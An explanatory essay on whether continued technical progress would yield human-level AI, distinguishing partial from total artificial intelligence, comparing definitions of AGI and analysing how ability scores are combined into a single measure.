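# Would further technical progress lead to machines as intelligent as people? Partial and total artificial intelligence

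## What does it mean to say that machine intelligence follows from progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a journey. Since work began in the 1950s, some researchers have expected their machines to become as intelligent as a person, and later more intelligent than any person. Often the only reason given is that machines keep improving and so will one day catch up. The expectation may be correct, but this argument combines several claims that each need their own evidence, and it does not specify how much of human intelligence machines would have to match.

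A narrow AI is a system for one task or a small fixed set of tasks, such as a chess program. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, gives the examples of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Each is superhuman in a single domain.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system competent across a broad range of cognitive tasks at about human level. Definitions differ on how broad the range is and what level counts. Genewein and colleagues set the level at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Other definitions, collected in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), require a machine that can do most economically valuable work, or most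 professions as well as a typical human. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) replies that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, and that by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

"Human level" means little without a stated reference, such as a typical adult, an expert or the best human alive. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ too much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools for the phrase alone to set a standard, and Genewein and colleagues add that the standard shifts as better technology lets people do more. The phrase also describes only how well a machine performs. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-level intelligence from human-like intelligence, which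 would work by processes comparable to ours, and a machine could have either without the other.

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains. Genewein and colleagues require that it reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology.

A machine's breadth of ability is separate from its level of ability. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general, though barely articulate. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that replaces the choice between narrow and general with five levels of breadth. A machine that matches or exceeds people in some abilities and not in others is partial AI, however many abilities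 it covers. Total AI would be a single system that matches people in every ability within a stated range.

### How present models are made

Most leading systems are products of deep learning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of their development. Developers first set up a neural network (layers of simple processing nodes, joined by connections of adjustable strength) and collect billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet. In pre-training, the network works through these examples and an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce its mistakes, so nobody writes the rules by hand. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The reward can come from human judgments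 or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computing power but helps with hard problems. Finally, developers add software, called a harness, that gives the model such things as a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer. The model can then work as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps with little supervision.

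Scaling up means doing this with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same hardware. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective" computing power. It is harder to predict how much the machines' abilities will improve as a result. Abilities might grow in proportion to effective computing power, or each further step might need several times as much of it as the step before. Genewein and colleagues leave open which will hold.

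### Four senses of "follows"

Someone who says that human-level machines follow from progress may be making any of four claims:

1. The possibility claim: human-level machines could exist. Neither logic nor the laws of nature rule them out.
2. The continuation claim: if technical progress goes on, human-level machines will come sooner or later.
3. The date claim: human-level machines will come by a stated year.
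4. The method claim: human-level machines will come by improving the methods now in use, with no need for a wholly different approach.

The date claim and the method claim each imply the possibility claim, but the possibility claim implies neither of them. In 1800, for example, birds were conclusive evidence that a body heavier than air can fly, but they were no evidence of when people would build a flying machine, or that they would do it by improving balloons, the method that worked at the time. The human brain may similarly show that matter can be intelligent, which is where the arguments from brain emulation and from evolution start, but nobody can infer from it when machines will be as intelligent as people or whether language models will become that intelligent.

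The continuation claim requires more than the premise that progress goes on. A machine that halves its distance from the human score every year improves forever but never reaches it. If only what ends at human level counts as progress, the claim is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Anyone making the claim has to specify what is progressing and why the steps should add up to human-level intelligence.

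### Turing, Dartmouth and Good

Early statements of the idea differ in which of these claims they make. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave a date for a fairly modest achievement. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes an "imitation game" in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

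Turing thought the problem was mainly one of programming. He estimated that a machine would need perhaps a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could fill that store in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed building a simple "child-machine" and teaching it, partly by reward and punishment, with the experimenter keeping the versions that learned best. This is much closer to present training than writing out the whole program would have been. Turing makes the larger claim only at the end of the paper, where he hopes, without giving a date, that machines will eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields".

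Turing suspected that people who insisted no machine would ever do certain things were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were clumsy and useful for only one purpose each. He thought this a poor basis for such a sweeping conclusion. The same doubt applies to the opposite generalisation, that because machines have improved for seventy years, improvement will continue indefinitely.

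Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) made a claim only about what is possible. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* asked for ten people to spend two months on the subject in the summer of 1956, at a meeting that Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* calls the birth of the field. The proposal conjectured that people can in principle describe every aspect of learning and "any other feature of intelligence" exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. The conjecture covers all of intelligence, but the proposal expected only partial progress that summer, a significant advance on one or more problems such as using language or forming concepts. The conjecture also relies on people describing intelligence, whereas a neural network learns grammar from examples without anyone having described grammar to it. Human-level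 machines could therefore be possible even if the conjecture is false because some feature of intelligence resists exact description.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, came nearest to deriving machine intelligence from progress as such. Good (1962) supposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could then probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In this sketch, nearly every advance after the lizard comes from spending more money. Good's grounds for thinking that baby and lizard differ mainly in cost are thin, namely that a lizard has a small brain.

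*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the version of the argument that people still quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (the proviso appears in the fuller quotation on the reading site Bookmate). Good also called it "more probable than not" that people would build the machine within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth), but they did not.

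Good can assume that the machine is skilled at designing machines only because it surpasses people at all intellectual activities. A partial AI might be brilliant at most things but mediocre at engineering. One that was brilliant at engineering and little else might still be enough to start the process.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's reasoning into premises and a conclusion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a title that borrows a common name for the intelligence explosion, starts by defining three levels. "AI", in this argument only, means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows, and each line holds only "absent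 defeaters":

1. Before long, AI will exist.
2. If AI arrives, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ arrives, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

The time clauses are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" is the sum of the three periods. In 2010, Chalmers thought that human-level AI would be a surprise within three decades but was somewhat more likely than not before 2100. He distrusted forecasts from hardware trends because he thought the bottleneck was software, and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He thought machine learning might find them, but doubted that direct programming would.

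A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Examples could include a nuclear war, a collective decision not to build such machines, or a successful effort to stop the people who try. In an account of a talk by Chalmers, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a critic took the term to cover anything that might get in the way. On that reading the argument would be nearly empty, since it would claim only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. The printed definition is narrower. If people try as hard as they can, in good conditions, and cannot work out how to do it, no defeater is present and the first premise is false. Chalmers admits that the distinction is not always clear, and resource limits are hard to classify. A lasting shortage of chips or electricity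 might count as bad conditions, or it might show that the capacity was never there.

Chalmers calls the first premise the equivalence premise, and it is the only one used to infer human-level machines from progress. The other two, the extension premise and the amplification premise, concern the step beyond human level. Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with the arguments from emulation and evolution, and treats the actual history of AI, in which every approach had proved surprisingly hard, as a reason for caution. He does reason from past progress to support the extension premise. He argues that new computing products soon become obsolete, so the first human-level machine should too, as long as it comes from an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He bases the amplification premise on a "proportionality thesis" linking gains in intelligence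 to gains in the ability to design it. So Chalmers does not make the everyday inference from steady improvement to human level, or at least does not rely on it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Doubts about the premises also add up. Each level includes the ones above it, so the probability of AI++ is the probability of AI, times that of AI+ given AI, times that of AI++ given AI+. Someone who puts each of these three probabilities at 0.8 should put superintelligence (AI++) at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. That person is fairly confident of every step but nearly undecided about the conclusion, and can consistently think human-level machines much more likely than superintelligent ones.

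### How the inference can fail

The simpler way for machines to fall short of human intelligence is for progress to stop. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress slows or levels off before 2030, for example because data or energy runs short, but also that it continues or speeds up. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large collectives of AI systems, because software can be copied exactly, run faster and share what it has learned in ways that brains cannot. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI in the 1990s, told Musser much the same: "The human level is an arbitrary point." This is a fair reason to doubt that machines would reach the human level and stay there, but a weaker reason to think they will reach it at all, since progress could also stop short of an arbitrary point.

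If progress stopped short of human level, that would refute the date claim and the method claim. It would not refute the possibility claim or the continuation claim, since the latter only concerns what happens if progress continues.

Progress could also continue without covering the whole of intelligence. Calculators became enormously faster without getting any closer to holding a conversation. Current models are far broader than calculators, so the comparison proves nothing about them, but the way developers train them gives some reason to expect gaps. Automatic checks of a model's answers provide cheap and plentiful reward for training, but they exist only for some tasks. The recent feats that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of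 nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. A computer can check much of each result. There is no such check for whether someone gave a friend good advice. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear how far gains will carry over to domains where training data are scarcer and performance is hard to assess.

If they do not carry over, the continuation claim is false, because progress continues and the scores keep rising but the result is still partial AI. Arguing from progress to total AI therefore requires a further premise, that progress will reach every ability in the range. Nobody can test that premise until the range has been stated.

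## What would "total" artificial intelligence be?

The term "total artificial intelligence" has no settled meaning. Writers who distinguish partial from total artificial intelligence usually call them "partial" and "full", and they define the boundary differently.

In *An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence*, Chassang, Thomsen and colleagues (2021) distinguish partial from total AI mainly by how a program works. Their "weak or partial" AI gives programmed responses within a narrow task, like the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. Their "strong or full" AI would mimic how the human brain works and find solutions that nobody had programmed, and they knew of no example. A program that taught itself only one skill would be hard to classify under these definitions.

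Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, grades machines by performance. Weak AGI works at the level of an average person. Partial AGI does most tasks at expert level but has limited independence. Full AGI does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above expert level, without help. Aguirre points out that no human has this last kind of intelligence.

The closest term to "total" artificial intelligence is "completeness", from Rosenbloom's *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (2023). Rosenbloom lists the aspects of what he calls full-spectrum intelligence, including lifelong learning, awareness, feelings, language, collaboration and education, and asks whether a piece of AI work aims at some or all of them. He distinguishes completeness from embodiment and from generality, which concerns how many different goals a machine can pursue. He admits that any such list is partly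 ad hoc.

The inference from progress needs a distinction between partial and total AI that does not depend on how a machine works inside. Total AI is a single system that matches people in every ability within a stated range. A machine that falls short in even one of those abilities is partial AI. Aguirre's partial AGI is partial AI by this standard, and his full AGI might be too, because "roughly all" leaves room for exceptions. The definition is incomplete until someone specifies which abilities are in the range, what counts as a single system and which people it has to match.

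### Four ranges

Most definitions of AGI cover cognitive tasks, meaning tasks that need no body. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine prominent definitions and also based their own on cognitive tasks. They think physical skill makes a system more general but is not a requirement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up also from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. The border between cognitive and physical tasks is blurry, since generation includes control of a body or a robot. This first version does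 not cover touch and smell in detail.

A wider range of abilities includes everything people do with their senses and bodies. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad based his Total Turing Test on this range, and it is the best-known use of the word "total" in this context. In Turing's imitation game, judge and machine exchange only text. Harnad (1991) objects in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that people can also recognise, handle and describe real objects. His test therefore requires a robot that can do everything real people can do, among objects and people, in a way that people cannot distinguish from a real person's behaviour. The robot only has to match an ordinary person, not a genius.

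Harnad also doubted that a machine could pass the pen-pal test without the robot's abilities. He knew of no species that has language but cannot act on the world, though many species act on it without language. A machine that knew words only through other words would be like someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language. Language models have weakened this argument. Developers trained the early ones on text alone, and Morris and colleagues note that modern models pass some versions of Turing's test. But Harnad's pen pal must correspond for as long as the judge likes, even a lifetime, and passing a test in a short conversation does not show that a machine could do that.

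The Total Turing Test is not quite a test for total AI, because a robot that did long division instantly would give itself away and fail, even though it more than matched people at division. The hierarchy Harnad later set out in *Minds, Machines and Turing* fits better. It runs from "subtotal" fragments of human ability to total verbal ability, then to total bodily ability, and finally to the inner workings of the body. At every step, "total" refers to a particular range. Robotics also has graded scales, such as the five levels proposed in *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025), which run from a robot that reliably does one thing, such as grasping an object, to an all-purpose robot that can meet a wide range of daily needs.

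Paid work is a third possible range. OpenAI's Charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, this covers plumbing and nursing as well as accountancy, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The range leaves out unpaid activities, such as comforting one's own child. It also changes with the market. If people stopped buying portraits, portrait painting would drop out of the range, and machines would be closer to covering it without having improved. The standard can also include cost. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites expert surveys that ask when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine could fail that standard by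 using too much electricity.

The last range consists of inner features such as understanding and consciousness. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, and his argument against that view bears on whether technical progress could ever cover this range. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of AGI because scientists have no agreed way to detect it. Harnad goes further, holding that no test of behaviour, including his own, could establish whether a machine is conscious. A robot that felt nothing might do everything a conscious robot does, and only the robot would know. If he is right, test scores, however high, can never show that machines are total over this range.

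A machine can be total over one range of tasks and partial over another. A program that matched people at everything they do at a desk would be total over cognitive tasks but still unable to make a bed. With a body as capable as a person's, it could become total over the bodily range too, and could then do nearly all paid work, except perhaps where customers insist on a human being. It might still feel nothing, whereas a machine with the inner life of a mouse would be conscious but unable to do accountancy. The only certain connection between these abilities and traits is that the bodily range includes the cognitive one, so a machine that is total over the bodily range is also total over cognitive tasks.

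### One machine for everything, or a machine for each thing

People often treat two claims about machines and tasks as one:

- For every task, some machine matches people at it.
- Some machine matches people at every task.

If M(m, t) means "machine m matches people at task t", ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is", then the first claim is ∀t ∃m M(m, t) and the second is ∃m ∀t M(m, t). The claims differ only in the order of ∀t and ∃m, but the second implies the first and not the reverse. For example, every child in a school has a mother, but the children do not all have the same mother.

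A person of moderate talent can play chess, translate and drive passably. The chess engine Stockfish plays better than any person. Suppose that a translation program were also as good as a professional translator, and a driving system as good as a careful driver. Some machine would then match people at each task, but no single machine would match them at all three, because each can do only its own task. Engineers could build a separate machine for each of a thousand more tasks, and every one would still be narrow AI.

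Total AI requires a single machine that can do every task, but much of the evidence that people offer for it concerns separate machines. Aguirre thinks that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, developers could probably construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. He may well be right, but this would show only that a different machine could do each task. The survey question about machines doing every task more cheaply than workers also allows a different machine for each task. OpenAI's definition may allow this too, since it uses the plural "systems", and Aguilera Briones takes economic definitions to cover "a system, or collection of systems".

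The difference may hardly matter to an employer, since a large enough collection of specialised machines could replace a large workforce. It matters more when a job mixes skills. A chauffeur might drive a visiting French grandmaster to a tournament, interpret for her on the way and discuss her last game. If such mixtures count as single tasks, it becomes harder to find a machine for every task. If "everything this person can do" counts as one very long task, a machine that can do that task can do everything the person can, and the two claims coincide. The gap between the claims therefore depends on how finely one divides the tasks. Machines could succeed at thousands of small, separate tasks without any one machine being able to do them all.

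It is harder to say what counts as a single system when a language model calls other programs as tools. If a model passes chess positions to Stockfish, sends French text to the translator and hands the steering to the driving system, Burnell and colleagues would test the whole assembly as one system. They argue that outsiders often cannot separate the parts, that tests of the bare model would not show how the product behaves, and that the human brain has specialised modules too. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical dates on the internet, the test measures how well it searches, not its memory. As a remedy, Burnell and colleagues propose giving the people in the comparison the same tools.

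Harnad might have objected to the assembly because he thought it unlikely that the human ability to play chess is a module separate from seeing, moving and reasoning. He may be right about people, but engineers have since built programs that play chess better than any person and do nothing else.

Treating assemblies as single systems seems right, but it needs a limit. Otherwise anyone could connect all the world's narrow programs to a switchboard and relabel the abilities of separate machines as those of a single one. A reasonable limit is that the same assembly must attempt every task, choose its own tools and carry information from one task to another, with nobody adding a part after seeing the question. The switchboard would then do well on every task for which it has a program but fail on the first one that nobody had foreseen.

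### Which people, and how much of the range?

Morris and colleagues compare a machine with adults who have the relevant skill, so only people fluent in English count when the skill is writing English. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Burnell and colleagues instead use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice of group can make a large difference. Most adults cannot play the violin, so a robot that played a recognisable tune badly would beat the typical adult but rank near the bottom among violinists. The ten faculties are broader than violin playing, so the difference is smaller for them, but it remains.

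Matching the typical adult in every faculty is a harder standard for a machine than it sounds. If the ten faculties varied independently among people, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but still less than half. A machine above the median in every faculty would therefore have a more even profile than most people.

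The mismatch becomes extreme when experts are the standard. Every profession has experts, but no person is expert in every profession. Aguirre's full AGI must be expert in all of them, and he compares it to a large group of top specialists combined in one mind. Someone can consistently believe that machines will match any typical adult at everything while doubting that one machine will ever match every expert.

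Definitions also differ on whether a machine must cover the whole range. OpenAI requires "most" valuable work, and Morris and colleagues require "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to set a percentage, but they expect it to be very high, though probably not 100, since individual people are inconsistent too. They also write that one can show a system is not an AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because a machine could manage most tasks and still fail some that any adult finds easy. If "most" is enough, such a machine could be an AGI and remain partial AI. Burnell and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties does not match the generality of human intelligence.

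### Skill and the ability to acquire it

All these standards measure what a machine can do now. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks this is the wrong thing to measure, because skill is only the product of intelligence. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills across a given range of tasks, after accounting for its priors, its experience and the tasks' generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system has built in before it starts. Experience is the practice or data it gets. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the tasks differ from what that experience prepared it for.

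Suppose two machines with no relevant prior knowledge reach the same strength at an unfamiliar board game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They would score equally on a skill test, but the faster learner would score far higher on Chollet's measure. Chollet controls for prior knowledge and experience because developers who can supply unlimited amounts of both can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it can hardly generalise, in which case its skill reflects how much work they did.

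This matters for total AI because the range of human tasks is open-ended. Morris and colleagues say that nobody could list every task or optimise a system for all of them in advance, so they consider the ability to learn new skills essential to generality. The switchboard lacks this ability. Rosenbloom adds that training a system fully before it starts work, as developers mostly do, only approximates learning over a lifetime.

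Efficient learning is not enough either. A newborn may be an excellent learner but lacks most adult skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Conversely, a machine might match people at every existing task after a wasteful amount of training, which would make it very useful but, on Chollet's measure, not very intelligent. The simplest way to account for both points is to count learning new skills as one of the abilities in the cognitive range. A total AI would then need the skills people have and the ability to learn new ones about as readily as people do.

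### Working alone

OpenAI includes independence in its definition with the words "highly autonomous". Aguirre does the same and suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an agent that acts by itself. They require only that a system could do the work, not that anyone has put it to work, since law, ethics or custom might keep a capable machine out of a job. A machine that could diagnose illness as well as a doctor would still have that ability if the law banned it from practising.

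That argument is sound for deployment, but developers can test whether a system works unaided without deploying it. Some weaknesses show up only in long tasks. A machine that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time has about a 54 per cent chance (0.97 to the power of 20) of completing a 20-step job without error. Aguirre uses this calculation to show how reliable people must be, since they do such jobs all the time. The help a system gets can matter even for short tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in principle but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most users found it hard to write the instructions that produced its best images.

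### The leading definitions compared

The table sets the definitions side by side, with DeepMind's 2023 and 2026 versions in separate columns.

| Choice | OpenAI, Charter | Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Burnell and colleagues, 2026 | *On the Measure of Intelligence*, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Economically valuable work | Non-physical tasks | Ten cognitive faculties | A stated scope of tasks, human in the case of general AI |
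| How much of it | Most | Most, with no fixed percentage | All ten faculties | A measure over the scope, with no pass mark |
| One system? | Unclear ("systems") | Yes | Yes, including built-in tools | Yes |
| Reference group | "Humans" | Adults with the relevant skill | Representative adults with upper secondary education | Humans, with similar built-in knowledge |
| Skill or learning | Skill | Both | Both | Efficiency of learning |
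| Independent work | Required | Separate scale | Separate tests of real use | Not in the definition |

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that the wording of OpenAI's Charter has stayed the same since at least March 2019, but the company has also used other criteria. Its contract with Microsoft would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a more definite criterion. Willison cites reports from 2024 that they settled on systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. That threshold doesn't specify a range of abilities, and a sufficiently lucrative narrow AI could in theory reach it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of experts would verify any announcement of AGI, though The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* found no public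 criteria for the panel to apply. New terms in April 2026 appear to have ended the clause. In a new statement of principles that week, OpenAI urged society to grapple with "each successive level of AI capability" (Euronews, 2026), which is closer to DeepMind's levels than to a single threshold.

Chollet based the ARC-AGI benchmarks on his definition. They are sets of novel puzzles that people solve easily, and they test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Total AI would have to handle a much wider range of cognitive tasks, so a perfect score would not by itself demonstrate it.

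Aguilera Briones used several definitions of AGI to test the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only if AGI means superior performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed on DeepMind's levels, on Chollet's measure and on a psychometric definition that divides the mind into ten domains. He could not judge it on the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, and newer systems might score differently. But the disagreement came from the definitions, since he used the same evidence each time, and better machines would not remove it unless they satisfied every definition.

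## Can partial and total intelligence be put on one scale?

People who call machines "halfway" to human intelligence assume a scale with partial AI somewhere along it and total AI at the top. Building that scale requires combining many abilities into a single number, and the result depends heavily on the method used.

### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* offers such a scale. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues based it on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sums up about a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory has three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals are now based on it.

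Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, adapted human tests for each, and made each worth a tenth of the total score. A score of 100 per cent means AGI. They left out motor skill and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) finds that the ten omit six of the sixteen broad abilities on a standard list, including smell, touch and bodily movement.

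The table gives the results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, with each domain marked out of 100.

| Domain | What the tasks test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from letters to whole texts | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 70 |
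| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without making them up | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 30 | 30 |
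| **Total** | Ten equal weights | **27** | **57** |

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains where GPT-5 lost its points. Khoja also worked on the definition. Much of the trouble was with images. Leading models did worse than most people on a visual reasoning test but better than most when they got the same puzzles as text, so the weakness was probably in seeing rather than reasoning. GPT-5 also made up answers to more than 30 per cent of the questions in a test of very specific facts. It scored zero for memory storage because developers freeze a model after training, so it learns nothing lasting from its work.

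These scores date from 2025. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave no scores for later models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 scores that November. The reasoning score, at least, is probably out of date. GPT-5 got no points for working out an unstated rule from feedback. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system picks up new skills in unfamiliar environments. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it, and 99.9 per cent when it used OpenAI's own harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The profile is therefore useful for showing how a total works, but not for judging what machines can do now.

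The scale caps each domain at 100, however far a machine exceeds people in it. GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates much faster than people do, but it got only 30 for speed, because it earned full marks on those three tests and nothing on the other seven. Without the cap, a machine could average 100 by scoring 1,000 in mathematics and zero in everything else. Because the cap means the average reaches 100 only if every domain does, Aguilera Briones is right that the definition requires a machine to match people in all of them.

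An average below 100 is a much poorer guide to what a system lacks. Khoja estimated a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model with a total above 95 by the end of 2028. A model that scored 100 in nine domains and 51 in the tenth would pass that mark but still be partial AI. Hendrycks and colleagues concede the general point, writing that a system with a total of 90 and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

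### How much a strength can make up for a weakness

The degree to which a measure lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another is its compensability. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes it adjustable with a family of formulas called generalised means. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the mean with exponent p is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, then takes the p-th root. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and a point gained on any score raises the result equally. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ and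 so on). As p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

The next table applies the four rules to GPT-5's profile, first unchanged and then with the memory storage score raised from 0 to 1 or 30.

| Rule | p | Storage at 0 | Storage at 1 | Storage at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 57 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 39 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0 | 9 | 49 |
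| Weakest domain | towards −∞ | 0 | 1 | 30 |

GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because a single zero score makes the whole product zero. Fourati nevertheless reports 16 per cent. (That calculation starts from the 58 per cent total in the definition's first version, but this makes little difference.) The figure comes from replacing every zero with 0.000001 so that the calculations don't collapse. If the scores run from 0 to 1, this turns a true mean of zero into about 15 per cent. If they run from 0 to 100, as in the published formula, it gives about 10 per cent. A replacement value a thousand times smaller would halve either result. So the 16 per cent mostly reflects the choice of replacement value, and we can learn very little about GPT-5 from it.

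The column for a storage score of 1 shows a related problem. Raising that score from 0 to 1 lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 39, while the next 29 points add only 15 more. A zero means that the system failed the items that happened to be on the test, and one easier item might have earned it the point. A geometric mean therefore means little when one of the scores is near zero.

Fourati prefers to average the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5. In support, he points out that GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and that GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on a hard reasoning benchmark. This support is weak because he uses a different benchmark for each model, and anyone can find a test hard enough to produce a low percentage.

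The argument for being strict at all is better. Human abilities depend on each other, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term memory, and engineers know that one bad part can hold back a whole machine. But strengths sometimes compensate for weaknesses. A forgetful person can keep a diary. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, earned a university degree and wrote books. Yet she would have scored zero in two of the ten domains, so every rule with p at or below zero would have given her a total of zero, which is an absurd measure of her intelligence.

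A system's lowest domain score can be a reasonable test of whether it has every ability on the list, as total AI requires. "Total" therefore belongs at the strict end of Fourati's family of measures, where no strength makes up for any weakness. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the average score more than doubled, but the lowest domain score stayed at zero, so the strictest measure shows no progress.

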